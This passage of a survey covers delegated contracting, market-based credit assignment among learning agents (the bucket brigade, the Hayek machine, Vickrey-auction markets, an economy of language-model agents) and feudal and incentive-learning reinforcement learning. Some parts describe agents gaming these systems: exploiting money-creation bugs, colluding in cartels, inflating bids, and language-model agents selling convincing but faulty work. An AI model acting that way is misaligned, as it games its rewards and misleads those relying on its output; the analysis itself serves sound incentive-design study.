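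Delegation can still benefit the principal, because a principal that deals with both agents in private can't credibly promise the bonuses it would choose if the contracts were public. If it could publish them, it would promise each agent 0.25. Suppose it promises the same bonuses privately and the first agent believes it. The first agent's effort is then fixed, so the principal does best to offer the second agent only 0.1875. The second agent then works less, which reduces the first agent's chance of a bonus, but the principal doesn't take that loss into account. Both agents foresee the cut, and the bonuses settle at 0.2 each.

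A leader has no such worry about the subagent's contract, because the leader wrote it. The leader's effort responds more strongly to the bonus, so it is worthwhile for the principal to offer a larger one. The table compares the results for two equally skilled agents and gives the principal's profit as a percentage of what it would earn with public contracts.

| Skill of each agent | Who divides the bonus | Total bonus | Split | Principal's profit |
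|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Principal, in private | 0.40 | 50/50 | 96% |
| 0.5 | Leader | 0.44 | 75/25 | 85% |
| 0.8 | Principal, in private | 0.57 | 50/50 | 56% |
| 0.8 | Leader | 0.64 | 60/40 | 68% |

The principal loses about 11% by delegating at a skill of 0.5 and breaks even at about 0.69. At 0.8, it gains about 22% because secrecy does more damage there and the leader takes less. Even the subagent benefits at 0.8. Its bonus on success falls from 0.29 to 0.26, but success becomes 45% more likely because the leader works much harder.

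If the agents differ in skill, the principal should let the more skilled one divide the budget. With skills of 0.8 and 0.2, the best split gives the skilled agent 80%. The skilled agent would take 90%, which is close to that, while the less skilled agent would give it only 40%.

Buffa and colleagues also find that delegation can benefit the principal even if the leader sees the subagent's contract under both arrangements. A principal that contracts with both agents overpays the subagent and reduces the other agent's hidden bonus, because the subagent's visible bonus motivates both of them. The subagent expects this and doubts that its partner has much reason to work. Under a leader, the subagent has no such doubt because it can rely on the leader to keep a large share. This advantage appears only when both agents are highly skilled.

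This does not contradict the revelation principle, because the principal here cannot commit not to change one agent's contract without the other knowing. When contracts are public, delegation is never the best choice in this model. A principal that can publish everyone's pay should therefore do so before it considers appointing a leader.

The model fits several arrangements. A company that borrows from a syndicate usually contracts only with the lead bank, which decides what the other banks earn. At Credit Suisse, headquarters set a bonus pool for each division, and team leaders largely decided how their members shared the money. Buffa and colleagues offer these as examples of where the model applies, not as tests of it, and acknowledge that such hierarchies surely have other causes.

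### The architect and the builder

The leader in that model sees the subagent's contract but not its work. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study a case where one agent can judge the other. An architect draws a blueprint and gives it to a builder, who can tell from it whether the architect worked hard. Nobody can see whether the builder works hard. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and neither agent has any money of its own.

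Suppose a good blueprint costs the architect 9 in effort and careful building costs the builder 6. The project succeeds 90% of the time if both work, 60% if only the architect does, 50% if only the builder does and 20% if neither does. Given a good blueprint, the builder needs a bonus of 20 on success to build carefully. The architect would accept a bonus of 10 on success, which on average just covers its effort, if the payment also depends on the quality of the blueprint. The principal would pay 27 on average.

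The principal could make the architect's payment depend on quality by asking the builder for a report. But an architect who has delivered a bad blueprint can offer the builder 4 of its own 10 in pay to keep quiet. The builder accepts because its wage doesn't depend on the report. The architect then makes 3 on average for no effort, while honest work would have left it with nothing after costs.

The principal does better to make the builder the general contractor, paying it 30 on success and letting it pay the architect. After its own effort, the builder makes 12 on average if it pays 10 for a good blueprint, but only 9 if it builds from a bad one. So it buys the good blueprint, and the principal spends 27 on average without asking anyone for a report. Giving the architect the same 30 would be worse for the principal. The architect would draw a good blueprint but pay the builder nothing, because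 that would earn it 9 on average, while paying for careful building would leave it with zero.

However, the builder is the wrong person to divide the budget when the architect's effort costs a lot relative to what it adds and makes the builder more productive. Suppose the architect's effort costs 20 and the builder's costs 7.5. The project now succeeds 90% of the time if both work, 40% if only the builder does, 15% if only the architect does and 10% if neither does. The builder needs a bonus of 10 to work from a good blueprint but 25 to work from a bad one, because careful building adds much less when the plans are poor.

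Suppose the principal offers 38 on success. A builder in charge of the budget would make 6.7 if it paid for a good blueprint and 7.7 if it didn't, so it wouldn't pay for one. An architect in charge would make 5.2 whether it worked and paid the builder 10 or shirked and had to pay the builder 25. So 38 is just enough to make the architect work, while the builder would need to be offered 40. The two agents together would make 1 more if the architect shirked, but all of it would go to the builder.

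Who holds the budget matters only because of limited liability, which here means that the builder has nothing to pay with until the project succeeds. A builder with savings would pay the architect in advance to shirk, and the two would share the gain. The principal could also sell the whole project to a builder with ample funds for a fixed price, like the advance charge to the platform in the previous section. In the example with the cheaper blueprint, that would cut the principal's outlay from 27 to 15, the combined cost of the two efforts.

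Sometimes neither agent should hold the whole budget. If the project has a fair chance of success without careful building, an architect who controls the budget may keep the builder's money and risk failure. The principal then pays both agents directly and lets them make any side deals they like. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when agents can collude, one of these simple arrangements always does as well as any scheme based on public reports. Their proof assumes that agents with several possible side deals choose the one the principal likes best, an assumption that favors both delegation and the alternatives.

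The result can fail if the principal pays wages in secret and sets each wage at random, sometimes at zero. An architect who has promised a bribe can then claim to have received nothing, and the builder cannot prove otherwise. Since the builder cannot trust the promise, it has no reason to lie, and the principal can go back to asking for reports. In the example with the expensive blueprint, the principal's average outlay would fall from 34.2 to 29. But Baliga and Sjöström doubt that a court could enforce random wages.

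The principal can instead keep the reports secret, as a dean does with confidential letters about a colleague's tenure. This also stops the architect from buying the builder's silence, but it lets the principal cheat by paying the builder to report that the architect shirked and then withholding the architect's wage. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the principal can make such deals, it gains nothing from secret reports.

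### Limiting what the delegate may offer

Besides choosing who holds the budget and how large it is, the principal could restrict what the holder may do with it. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a principal that never communicates with the supplier but can decide in advance which menus of contracts its delegate may offer. The delegate offers one of the permitted menus, and the supplier picks a contract from it or rejects them all.

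A principal that delegates can provably achieve almost everything it could by dealing with both parties directly. The exception arises because the delegate's choice of menu can reveal what the delegate knows, so the supplier must be willing to take part and report honestly no matter what the delegate knows. In a central scheme, the supplier only has to be willing on average, before it learns anything about the delegate.

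One application is a purchasing division that values purchases more than the organisation does. Suppose the division values an item at *b*, which only the division knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The organisation values the item at 0.8*b* because the money has other uses. The supplier's cost is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the division is free to choose its offer, it offers *b*/2, and the organisation earns 0.050 on average. If the organisation set one price without knowing *b*, it would earn 0.040.

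Thereze and Vaidya show that, under a standard condition on the distribution of *b*, the best restriction is a cap on the division's offer. Divisions that want to go higher offer the cap. In this example, the best cap is a price of 1/3, and the organisation earns about 0.052, compared with 0.053 if it knew *b* and set the price itself. The cap recovers more than half of what the organisation lost because of the division's taste for buying. With variable quantities, the organisation can cap the division's expected spending, or sometimes just publish a maximum price for each quantity.

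The loss can be much larger in other settings. When two people with similar prospects own an asset jointly and neither holds more than three quarters, a central mechanism can always transfer it to whoever values it more, without a subsidy. If the principal instead delegates to one owner, who then deals with the other, no set of permitted menus achieves this, whatever their shares.

An intermediary that keeps what it doesn't pay out pays too little, unlike a purchasing division, which pays too much. The natural restriction is therefore a minimum payment. For the job worth 1 in the previous section, the principal could promise the intermediary 1/2 plus a small fee and require it to offer the worker 1/2. That would restore nearly all of the lost value. But like the wage-based reward in that section, it works only if the principal knows what the worker really receives. Thereze and Vaidya assume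 that the principal can observe and enforce the terms the intermediary offers.

### Where programs may not fit

These models describe people and firms, and several of their assumptions look doubtful for software agents. In Buffa and colleagues' model, the advantage of having a leader depends on contracts being private. An operator that runs all the agents could remove that advantage by showing each agent the others' payment rules. In an open market, however, a program that hires another company's program has little way of knowing what else that company has promised or changed.

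The agents in the model also reason about cuts they cannot see. A program that believes the principal's promise would work as if the contracts were public. The principal could then exploit the program, but appointing a leader would not increase effort. The 13% loss also assumes that a subagent works less when it earns less. If its effort doesn't depend on its share, a leader that keeps the entire bonus does not harm the result.

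The builder has an advantage because it can judge a blueprint without effort. A program that receives a dataset or code from another program may need a lot of computing to find out whether it is any good, and may still be wrong. If the builder in the example with the cheaper blueprint could not judge it, the architect would need its own bonus of 22.5 on success, and the principal's outlay would rise from 27 to about 38.

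Limited liability is partly a choice when the agents are programs. A program owns nothing, but the company that runs it can post a deposit, and a large enough deposit would let the principal sell the project to the builder after all. Random secret wages might also be easier to arrange through a payment system than through a court. The system could fix the random draws in advance, encrypt them, and reveal them only to an auditor. It would have to hide each program's balance from the others, so it couldn't pay on a public ledger that they can all read.

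## Agents that buy control from the agent before them

The leaders and contractors described so far hire someone, wait for the reward and pay out of it. Computer scientists have also tried the reverse order, in which each agent pays the previous one for the right to continue the work, before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. The principal rewards only the last agent to act. Each earlier agent is paid by its successor, which sets the amount through its bid.

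The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A reward often arrives after a long series of actions, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A market in which agents pay each other could solve it without anyone judging the individual steps.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland described the best-known early market of this kind, the bucket brigade, in 1985. It works like this:

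1. Every agent that can act on the current state of the task makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, then acts. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the system itself, or "the house".
3. The agents bid for the new state, and the winner pays the agent that has just acted.
4. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the outside reward.

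Suppose a gatherer collects data, an analyst works on it and a writer produces the answer. They bid 20, 50 and 80, and a correct answer earns 100.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer | 20 to the house | 50 from the analyst | 30 |
| Analyst | 50 to the gatherer | 80 from the writer | 30 |
| Writer | 80 to the analyst | 100 from the principal | 20 |

If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 80 and the other two keep their profits. If this happens often, the writer will go broke or bid less, and only then will the analyst earn less. Bad results therefore affect the agents one at a time, from last to first.

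An idle agent can't make money by inserting itself once before the writer. It would have to bid more than 80, say 81, to win the auction, and pay that to the analyst. Since it changes nothing, the writer still bids 80, and the idle agent loses 1. An agent that checked the analysis, making the state worth 90 to the writer, would gain 9. The crowdsourcing platform in an earlier section could keep a margin because it alone had access to the workers, whereas an agent in the bucket brigade has to outbid everyone else for its place.

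Paying first, like the fixed fee discussed earlier, makes the writer bear the whole loss from a wrong answer, but the writer needs to have 80 before it earns anything.

The reward reaches the earlier agents only if agents compete at each later step, because every agent would like to bid as little as it can. The writer bids 80 only because some rival would bid nearly as much. If nobody else could write the answer, the writer could bid 1 and keep 99, and the analyst would lose 49.

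### The Hayek machine

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum built the Hayek machine, a market of small programs named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices carry knowledge no central planner could gather. The price of using an agent comes to estimate the future reward from using it, and the auction picks the agent with the highest estimate. A new agent can enter only if it does better than its direct competitors. Baum published a fuller account in 1999, and Baum and Durdanovic tested a later version on harder problems in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000).

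In that version, each agent is a program with a balance of money. Before an auction, it simulates its own actions on the current state and computes a number as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number or its whole balance, whichever is lower. An agent whose balance exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital, and later takes about a tenth of the copy's profit. All agents pay a tiny tax on the computing they use. The machine removes any agent whose balance falls below its starting capital and returns the remaining money to the agent's creator.

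Baum's design is based on two rules. Conservation of money means that whatever one agent pays, another receives. Property rights mean that everything belongs to some agent and nobody can take it without the owner's consent. The machine sells the whole world to one agent at a time, and only that agent may act on it, sell it or collect rewards from it. An owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If agents make only profitable trades under these rules, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the system as a whole.

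Holland's earlier classifier systems, which used the bucket brigade, broke the rules because many agents were active at once and usually shared the reward. If four agents share a reward of 100 and a fifth joins and reduces it to 90, the fifth collects 18 for doing harm, while the others drop from 25 to 18 each. Baum and Durdanovic argue that this kind of flaw kept classifier systems from sustaining chains of more than a few agents. They find the same lack of property rights in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb.

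They also broke each rule to test its effect. In one set of runs, the machine picked each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. An owner could then lose the world to a low bidder. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, while the intact machine could handle hundreds. This is probably because even occasional wins by useless agents interrupt most long chains of useful steps. If a useful agent bids 80 and a useless one bids 5 at every step, the useless one wins about 6% of the time, and a chain of 100 useful steps would run uninterrupted only about once in 430 attempts.

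Breaking the conservation of money did as much damage. When new agents brought in outside money, or a bug created some, the agents learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the task. When the tax was too high, money drained out of the economy until the only agents left were those that behaved more or less at random.

The blocks come from Blocks World, a standard test problem. The machine has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks one at a time among three other stacks, and it earns a reward only if the copy is correct when it announces that it has finished. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. A neural network trained by a standard method handled stacks of eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market, handled about four. The 200-block result relied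 on a built-in function that counts the correctly placed blocks. Without it, the machine reached about 50 blocks.

The machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. Across all its runs, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, but at most nine in any one run. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles.

In one Rush Hour solution, the winning bids were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the reward was 13. The first three agents made profits of 0.62, 1.84 and 4.53. A fourth agent won the last two auctions, so it paid the 13.85 to itself and lost 0.74 on this puzzle. It remained in the system because it made money on other puzzles.

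The Hayek machine's limits seem to have had little to do with incentives. On Rubik's cube, for example, it stopped improving when the next useful piece of code was too long for it to find.

### Paying the second-highest bid

Baum had observed that an agent should bid the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts next. But nobody had proved that agents seeking their own profit would do so. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) proved it for a market that uses the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

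In such an auction, an agent's best bid is exactly what winning is worth to it. Its bid affects only whether it wins, because the winner pays the highest rival bid. The workers' cost reports in the crowdsourcing example work the same way. Suppose the state is worth 100 to the writer. If the highest rival bid is 80, a bid of 100 wins and earns the writer 20. Any other bid above 80 would earn the same, and a bid below 80 would lose. If the highest rival bid is 110, the writer could win only by paying 110 and losing 10.

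Linking these auctions in a chain requires a rule for what the seller receives. If the seller gets the highest bid while the buyer pays the second-highest, the system creates money, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. For example, the writer could bid 500 and pay 80, while the analyst receives 500. If the seller gets only the second-highest bid, money is conserved, but the analyst's pay depends on the runner-up's bid. With no other bidder, the analyst earns nothing, however good its work.

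The remedy is to include at least two copies of every agent. A copy values the state exactly as the original does, so when both bid truthfully the second-highest bid equals the highest. The buyer then pays what it bid and the seller receives the full value.

Chang and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium in this market, meaning that no agent gains by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. When all agents bid truthfully, the best agent wins each auction and the whole system acts optimally. The theorem assumes that each agent does one fixed thing whenever it wins, so hidden effort, which was a problem for earlier payers, can't arise. It also assumes that the agents already know what each state is worth to them, so it doesn't guarantee that they will learn to bid truthfully.

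The auction can also have bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. If the task has a limited number of steps, truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding every bid that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. But a learning program may not discard such bids.

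In the experiments, small neural networks learned how much to bid. The first test had four options worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second-price auction with copies produced bids closest to those values. The next was a line of six states with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end. Here Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules, each with and without copies:

- Under the bucket brigade, the buyer pays its own bid to the seller. Without copies, the bids fell to nearly zero because each agent learned to pay as little as it could.
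- Under the plain Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the highest. Bubbles appeared even with copies, and agents that moved the wrong way outbid those that moved the right way.
- Under the credit-conserving rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount. With copies, this rule learned fastest and produced bids closest to the true values.

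No rule found the best route without copies.

An appendix to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* explains another failure under the credit-conserving rule. At a place called Home, agent A can move to another called Away for a reward of 0.5, or agent B can stay put for 0.3. From Away, B can return to Home for 0.5, while A can only fall into a trap with endless losses. The best plan is to go back and forth, earning 0.5 a step. But A bids nothing at Away, so the second-highest bid there is zero and A receives nothing for getting the system there. Acting at Home is worth only 0.5 to A, so that is its bid. B can stay at Home, collect 0.3 and sell control back to itself at A's bid of 0.5, so it bids 0.8. B wins every time and the system never leaves Home. A second copy of B would bid against the first at Away, which would give A a reason to go there.

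The market did well in two larger tests. In a navigation task, it adapted faster to a change of goal than a single learner choosing among the same pre-trained skills. In an image task, it learned to combine rotations and shifts so that a classifier could recognise displaced handwritten digits, succeeding 93% of the time. Each result is an average of only three runs.

### An economy of language-model agents

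*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) applied the bucket brigade to language models. Within each experiment, all the agents run on the same model, whose weights never change, and they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. One prompt determines whether an agent wakes up in a given situation, and another tells it what to do. Of the agents that are awake, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first to act. The last agent to act collects the reward.

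When a new agent first activates, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it wins and gets a trial. Its bid never changes after that, and its survival depends on its profits. If the agent bids 81 and brings in 90 on average, it gains an average of 9 each time it acts. If it brings in only 70 on average, it loses an average of 11 each time and eventually goes bankrupt. Agents also pay a periodic rent, which eliminates those that never act.

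The system removes bankrupt agents and replaces them either by copying the richest agent with small changes to its prompt (exploitation) or by rewriting a failed agent's prompt to correct what went wrong (exploration). Whenever a task bankrupts an agent, the system restores the survivors' balances and repeats the task without that agent, so that a seller can't keep money its buyer never had.

However, new agents start with money that the published algorithm doesn't deduct from any other agent, which breaks Baum's first rule. Qi and colleagues varied the rent and the rewards but not this feature, so its effect is unknown.

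Payments stop during testing. The bids then serve only as a fixed ranking that decides which agent acts when several wake up.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They restricted each agent so that it couldn't do the job alone, for example by giving it a single tool, a single role or a low limit on how much it could write.

| Task | Market of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
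| MATH, competition mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent |
| MATH, with Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | 44.3% for a single unrestricted agent |
| Finance-Agent-Bench, questions about company filings | 60.0% | 45.0% for a single agent, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| FrontierScience-Research, open-ended science problems | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% and 5.0% for GEA, a self-improving system |
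| Chip accelerator design, energy multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent, 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised search method |
| Cloudcast, cost of sending data between clouds | $673 on average, $657 at best | $930 for OpenEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent |

On MATH, the Llama agents beat the single, unrestricted agent in their best run but not on average. They scored 15.9% before training and 57.0% in the best run, but their mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The comparison is inexact because the 51.9% is an officially reported score, not one that Qi and colleagues measured. The market made up for much of a severe handicap, since its agents could write only short passages, and it improved on the hardest problems from about 10% to 20%. Accuracy also depended on the order of training, ending at about 57% when the problems went from easy to hard and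 about 47% in the reverse order.

The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one question is worth five percentage points, and the gap between 60% and 45% on the finance test is three questions. In accelerator design, a single agent running on the same model achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over DOSA, so the market added about one tenth.

The strongest result is on Cloudcast. According to the project page for *Economy of Minds*, the agents repeatedly edit one program, starting from a version that costs about $1,035 to run. They cut that cost by about 35% on average, compared with about 10% for OpenEvolve. They used 30 rounds and OpenEvolve used 300, although one of their rounds could include more than 20 steps.

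Qi and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Benchmark | Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| MATH | Rent ten times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| MATH | Reward cut to a fifth | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| MATH | Reward four times higher | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Finance | Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Finance | No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
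| Finance | No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Finance | No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean finance score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question, and the system still did slightly better than the single agent. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, and removing exploitation lowered it by 19. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting and copying prompts. On Cloudcast, for example, the agent that requested evaluations acquired an instruction to start with checks that use few resources. Payments could still matter indirectly, because an agent's wealth determines whether the system copies it. A run that chose which agents to copy by another measure of success would help show whether they do.

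When Qi and colleagues added an agent with all the tools to the finance test, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists kept multiplying.

They also prove that the highest surviving bids approach the value of the best available agent if situations recur, payoffs are stable and the system always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent. The condition on payoffs is hard to meet because an agent's earnings include the next agent's bid, which changes whenever a new agent takes over the next step.

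### Are these markets truthful?

The agents in these experiments had few opportunities to cheat, so we can't conclude that having to buy a place in the chain removes an agent's reason to cheat.

The agents had little freedom to bid strategically. In *Economy of Minds*, the system set every bid. Chang and colleagues' agents learned their own bids, but only to maximise the gain from one auction at a time, and the proof covers only such gains. Under the plain Vickrey rule, an agent that cared about its total earnings could do better. After winning one auction, it could bid 500 in the next, collect the 500 as the seller and pay only the second-highest bid as the buyer. The credit-conserving rule prevents this, but it relies on copies of an agent competing with each other. In the main experiments, the two copies shared one bidding policy. In an open market, one company might own both copies and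 would pay less if only one of them made a serious bid.

Even the idle agent is only sure to lose money if the other agents keep their bids fixed. Suppose it buys the state for 81 and then refuses to sell for less than 95, which it can do by outbidding the writer and paying itself. The answer is still worth 100 to the writer, so a writer that can adjust its bid will offer 96, and the idle agent makes 15 for doing nothing. Competition among writers would prevent this by pushing the original price close to 100, but a writer with few rivals would be vulnerable to it.

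The agents also had no way to pay each other outside the auction. Qi and colleagues' analysis implies that bankruptcy offers limited protection against side deals. Payments within a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as its members together don't lose money to everyone else.

Most of the agents also could not misrepresent what they were selling. In Blocks World and in Chang and colleagues' tasks, the simulator keeps track of the state, so no agent can make a wrong stack look right. Language-model agents hand over text, which can contain false figures or unsupported claims. After training, the all-tools agent's prompt included a warning not to rely on figures from earlier dialogue without checking them, which suggests that agents can also pass on errors unintentionally.

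Fixed bids make this problem worse. Suppose half of the analyst's drafts contain an error that the writer cannot detect and that makes the answer wrong. The writer pays 80 for every draft and receives 50 on average, so it loses 30 per task and goes bankrupt first, while the careless analyst still earns 30. A replacement writer that bid only on sound drafts would fix the problem, but it would have to recognise them, as the builder in the previous section could recognise a good blueprint.

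Qi and colleagues define a malicious agent as one that bids more than it brings in, and they prove that bankruptcy eventually removes such agents. An agent that sells convincing but faulty work may bring in more than it bids, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

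## Managers that set rewards in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The reward usually comes from the program's environment, such as a game, or from the developer, but one learning program can also reward another.

In the markets of the previous section, an agent's reward came from the next agent's bid. Here, a manager sets the reward of a worker below it. This reward may be just a number used in training, so the designer can choose whether the manager has to give anything up to provide it.

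### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed a hierarchy of learning programs modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the manager below it and rewards or punishes it for the result. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

The first is reward hiding, which means that a worker earns its reward for doing what its manager asked, whether or not that helped the manager. Suppose a manager sends a worker to the kitchen to look for a key that is actually in the hall. A worker that goes to the kitchen gets the reward, and one that wanders into the hall and finds the key gets nothing. This lets workers learn to follow instructions while the manager is still learning which instructions to give. The checker in the first section had to be rewarded based on the final answer, because nobody could observe its effort. A feudal manager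 can observe whether the worker completed the task, so the worker's reward doesn't have to depend on whether the manager chose the right task.

The second principle is information hiding: each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices. A worker doesn't know what order its manager received. The manager's superior knows only whether an order succeeded and at what cost, not how the manager carried it out.

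Dayan and Hinton tested the design in a 32-by-32 maze with a goal at an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller regions, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each region. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal within the current one. If the program is in the north-west quarter and the order is to go south, that quarter's manager chooses an order for the smaller region the program is in, and so on down the hierarchy until the lowest level takes one step. Control returns to a manager when the program enters a new region at that manager's level.

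Every level learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each situation. The estimates here depend on path length. A manager updates its estimate only if all the levels below followed their orders, because otherwise it would credit an order with the results of disobedience.

The hierarchy was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many steps on orders that its lower levels could not yet carry out. Later it found the goal much faster. It was also much faster after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the lower levels had already learned to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Workers also had to learn to carry out every possible order, including useless ones, and the division into regions sometimes led the program to take a longer route.

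*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. Its manager outputs a direction in which the network's internal description of the situation should change, rather than a place to go. The worker's extra reward depends on how closely the actual change matches that direction. A perfect match scores 1, a change at right angles scores 0, and a change in the opposite direction scores −1. The reward is the average score over the goals from the last ten steps.

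The worker maximises *R* + *αR*ᴵ, where *R* is the return from the environment, *R*ᴵ is the return from following the manager's goals, and *α* is a weight that the developer chooses. This relaxes Dayan and Hinton's principle, under which the worker would not see *R* at all. The manager learns from the environment's reward alone. The system did much better than a single network of about the same size on tasks with long delays before a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, many of the manager's goals corresponded to useful waypoints.

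Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to several workers. A central manager chooses subtasks for all the workers at once, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation* (2022). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still describes the same basic division of roles, in which a manager maximises the environment's reward and workers learn to reach the manager's subgoals.

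These managers have less power over rewards than the word "feudal" suggests. The manager picks the subgoal, but a formula written by the developer determines how much reward the worker gets for reaching it. Rewarding the worker also doesn't reduce the manager's own reward.

### Free rewards and costly rewards

Suppose a manager can choose the size of the reward as well as the task. Let *R* be what the manager earns from the environment and *g* the total reward it gives the worker. *R* depends on *g*, because rewards change what the worker learns to do. The manager could have either of two objectives:

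- If rewards are free, it maximises E[*R*], its expected earnings from the environment.
- If rewards are costly, it maximises E[*R* − *g*], its expected earnings minus what it gives away.

Suppose a worker can pull a lever, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the manager's by 10. If giving rewards doesn't reduce the manager's own reward, the manager does equally well whether it gives the worker 2 or 200 for the pull. It could also give the worker 5 for polishing the lever, which helps nobody. The manager's objective doesn't discourage this unless polishing distracts the worker from pulling.

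A manager that bears the cost of rewards has no reason to reward polishing, and it offers barely more than 1 for the pull. If it knows the worker's cost, the worker still pulls the lever, and the offer only affects how the two split the gain. But suppose the pull is worth 10 to the manager, and the worker's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 6, which only the worker knows. An offer of 6 always succeeds and leaves the manager 4. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and leaves it 9, or 4.5 on average. The manager therefore offers 1, and half the time the worker doesn't pull the lever, even though the pull is worth more than it costs. An intermediary's margin causes the same loss in a supply chain. A manager with free rewards would offer 6 or more, so the worker would always pull the lever.

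Giving the worker too much reward may do little harm within a single training run, because the worker can't spend its reward on anything. It matters more when the reward stands for money or computing time.

### Learning how much to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built an agent that learns what rewards to give other agents. Its objective is E[*R*] − *α*E[*g*], where *g* is the reward it gives out, so giving rewards doesn't directly lower the objective when *α* is 0 and lowers it by their full amount when *α* is 1. The recipient maximises its own reward from the environment plus the rewards it is given.

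An ordinary learner with an added "give reward" action usually does badly at this. The payment costs it something now, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from it, typically over several later rounds of play. Yang and colleagues' method, called LIO after the initials of "Learning to Incentivize Others", takes this delay into account:

1. The agents play a round, and each payer gives rewards according to its current payment rule.
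2. The recipients update their policies using those rewards.
3. The agents play another round with the updated policies.
4. Each payer works out how its payments changed the recipients' policies, and adjusts its payment rule to increase its own earnings in the new round, minus the weighted cost of the payments in the first.

The main test was a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, a player earns 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only if the other player pulls a lever and loses 1. The best possible total is 9, and two LIO agents came close to it, while ordinary learners ended up with a negative total. With three players, two of whom had to pull the lever, LIO agents came close to the best total of 8. They learned to reward players at the lever for pulling it and to give them almost nothing for other actions. The player at the door eventually received almost nothing from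 the other players.

The payer's partner fared worse in a one-sided version, where only the payer could use the door and only the partner could pull the lever. The partner, an ordinary learner, could have earned 0 by staying put, but it pulled the lever and averaged between −1 and 0, even after counting the payments. Yang and colleagues explain that the payer had to cover the full penalty of 1 for pulling the lever only at the start. Once the partner had formed the habit and was experimenting less, it kept pulling for less than 1, so the payer learned to underpay it. A worker in an economic model would have refused, but LIO's recipients can't reject a payment or leave the arrangement.

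Yang and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. They proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate if payments are free, as they were in the experiment, where *α* was 0. In the proof's formulas, each update raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting by the same amount, however far apart the two payments already are. The experiment kept payments below 3.

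When one LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it defected and rewarded the other player for cooperating. Compared with mutual defection, this cut the LIO agent's loss from 2 to 0 and raised the other player's loss, before rewards, from 2 to 3. The rewards made up for the other player's extra loss and were not deducted from the LIO agent's score. Both players could have benefited even if the rewards had been deducted, since the LIO agent gained 2 and the other player needed only a little over 1 to prefer cooperating. But their combined loss was 3, and mutual cooperation would have reduced it to 2.

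The third test, Cleanup, is a game in which apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. One LIO agent became a cleaner, and the other harvested apples and gave it rewards. Together they did nearly as well as a central learner trained to maximise their total reward. But Yang and colleagues set *α* to 0.0001, so giving the maximum reward of 2 at each of the 50 steps in a round would have reduced the harvester's objective by at most 0.01, or a hundredth of the reward for one apple.

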